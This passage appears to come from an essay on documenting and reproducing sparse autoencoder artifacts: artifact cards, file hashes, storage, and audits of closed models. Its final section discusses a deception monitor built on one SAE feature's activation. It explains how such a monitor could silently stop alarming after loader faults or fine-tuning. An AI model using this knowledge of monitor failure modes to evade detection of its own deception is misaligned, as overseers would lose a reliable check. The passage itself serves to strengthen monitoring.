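A small team may reasonably object to filling in twenty fields for an SAE that took three hours to train. People also tend to leave long forms blank, as the sparse documentation on Hugging Face suggests. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that existing cards there range from 11 characters to more than 18 million.

Software could fill in most of an artifact card. An SAELens training script already specifies the model, hook point, dataset, passage length, number of tokens and seed, so the upload function could copy them into the card. It could also compute the hashes and save the test activations. People would have to write only the known faults and limits. If even this is too much, the hashes, weight processing and test activations should come first, because they are the fields that prevent silent errors. Nobody seems to have measured how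 long such a card takes to complete, but it probably takes little time compared with tracking down one wrong number.

Artifacts take up far more storage than their cards, which are tiny. Bloom's layer-8 SAE has about 38 million numbers, which take up 151 MB at four bytes each. A set of 32 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features each, takes up about 34 GB, and keeping every seed and checkpoint multiplies this. Saving only the hashes isn't enough because, as *Selective Monocular Precession Estimation under Geometric and Evaluation Ambiguity* (2026) points out, a hash can confirm a file's identity only if someone still has the file.

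Teams don't need to keep everything. The versions that papers cite should have priority over intermediate checkpoints, and random controls may not need storing. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of activation steering, regenerates its 960 random directions from a recorded seed in a fixed order, then checks them against saved values.

A paper about one feature could include a file with only the parameters needed to compute that feature. Feature 18262 has an encoder row, a decoder column and a bias, which total 1,537 numbers. Adding b_dec brings the total to 2,305, or about 9 kB. With this file, readers can recompute the feature's activation and remove its contribution from the residual stream, even if the rest of the SAE is no longer available. The file wouldn't be enough for a TopK SAE, where a feature's activation also depends on whether other features are stronger.

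**Closed models.** A company that won't release its weights can still publish their hashes. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026), a study of blockchain addresses, describes its main results as auditable. Outsiders can't reproduce them because they depend on private data, but a reviewer with access can run one command and compare the output byte for byte. An AI company could make a finding about one of its models auditable in the same way, by inviting an outside evaluator to run the check.

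The hash would stop the company from quietly swapping in another model for the audit. It wouldn't show that customers are using the hashed model or help a researcher who has no access. A company's own list of hashes also doesn't establish when the company made them. *SteerCheck* writes a content hash to a log before anyone looks at the corresponding output, which is good practice, but outsiders have to trust the log. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* states that its list of hashes is neither a trusted timestamp nor third-party confirmation. Depositing the list with an independent archive would supply the date.

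**Validity.** Liang and colleagues write that "hashes identify bytes, not statistical validity". For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' programs saved activations in the wrong order, so almost every row of the file held the activation of the wrong example from the wrong layer. The file still had the right shape, and its contents had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the correct ones. Checking its hash would have confirmed that everyone had downloaded the same scrambled data, but would not have revealed the error.

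An artifact card should include file hashes. When two groups disagree about a result, matching hashes rule out different files as the cause, so the groups can move on to checking the code and settings. But a long table of hashes can make a paper look more reliable than it is. Reviewers should treat a hash like the catalogue number on a chemical sample, which helps others obtain the same sample but isn't evidence that the experiment worked.

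### Safety claims that cite a feature

The stakes are higher when a developer uses a feature as a safeguard. Suppose a company says that it monitors its model for deception by raising an alarm when the activation of one SAE feature exceeds 3. The claim depends on the exact model, SAE, hook point, loader, feature index and threshold, and it may have to hold for months while the company updates the model and its software.

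If any of these changes, the monitor may stop raising alarms, which looks the same as a model that has stopped deceiving. The missing scale factor described earlier could have this effect. The hashes of the model and the SAE would still match, because the fault would be in the loader. So when the monitor starts, it should both check the hashes and reproduce the card's test activations, and it should not run if either check fails.

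These checks confirm that the monitor works as it did when the company tested it, but not that the feature still detects deception in an updated model. Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change which features are associated with harmful requests. A safety claim about a feature should therefore name the exact model it covers, and if the company changes the weights, the claim should lapse until someone repeats the test. Repeating it every few weeks could be expensive, which is a reason to automate it.
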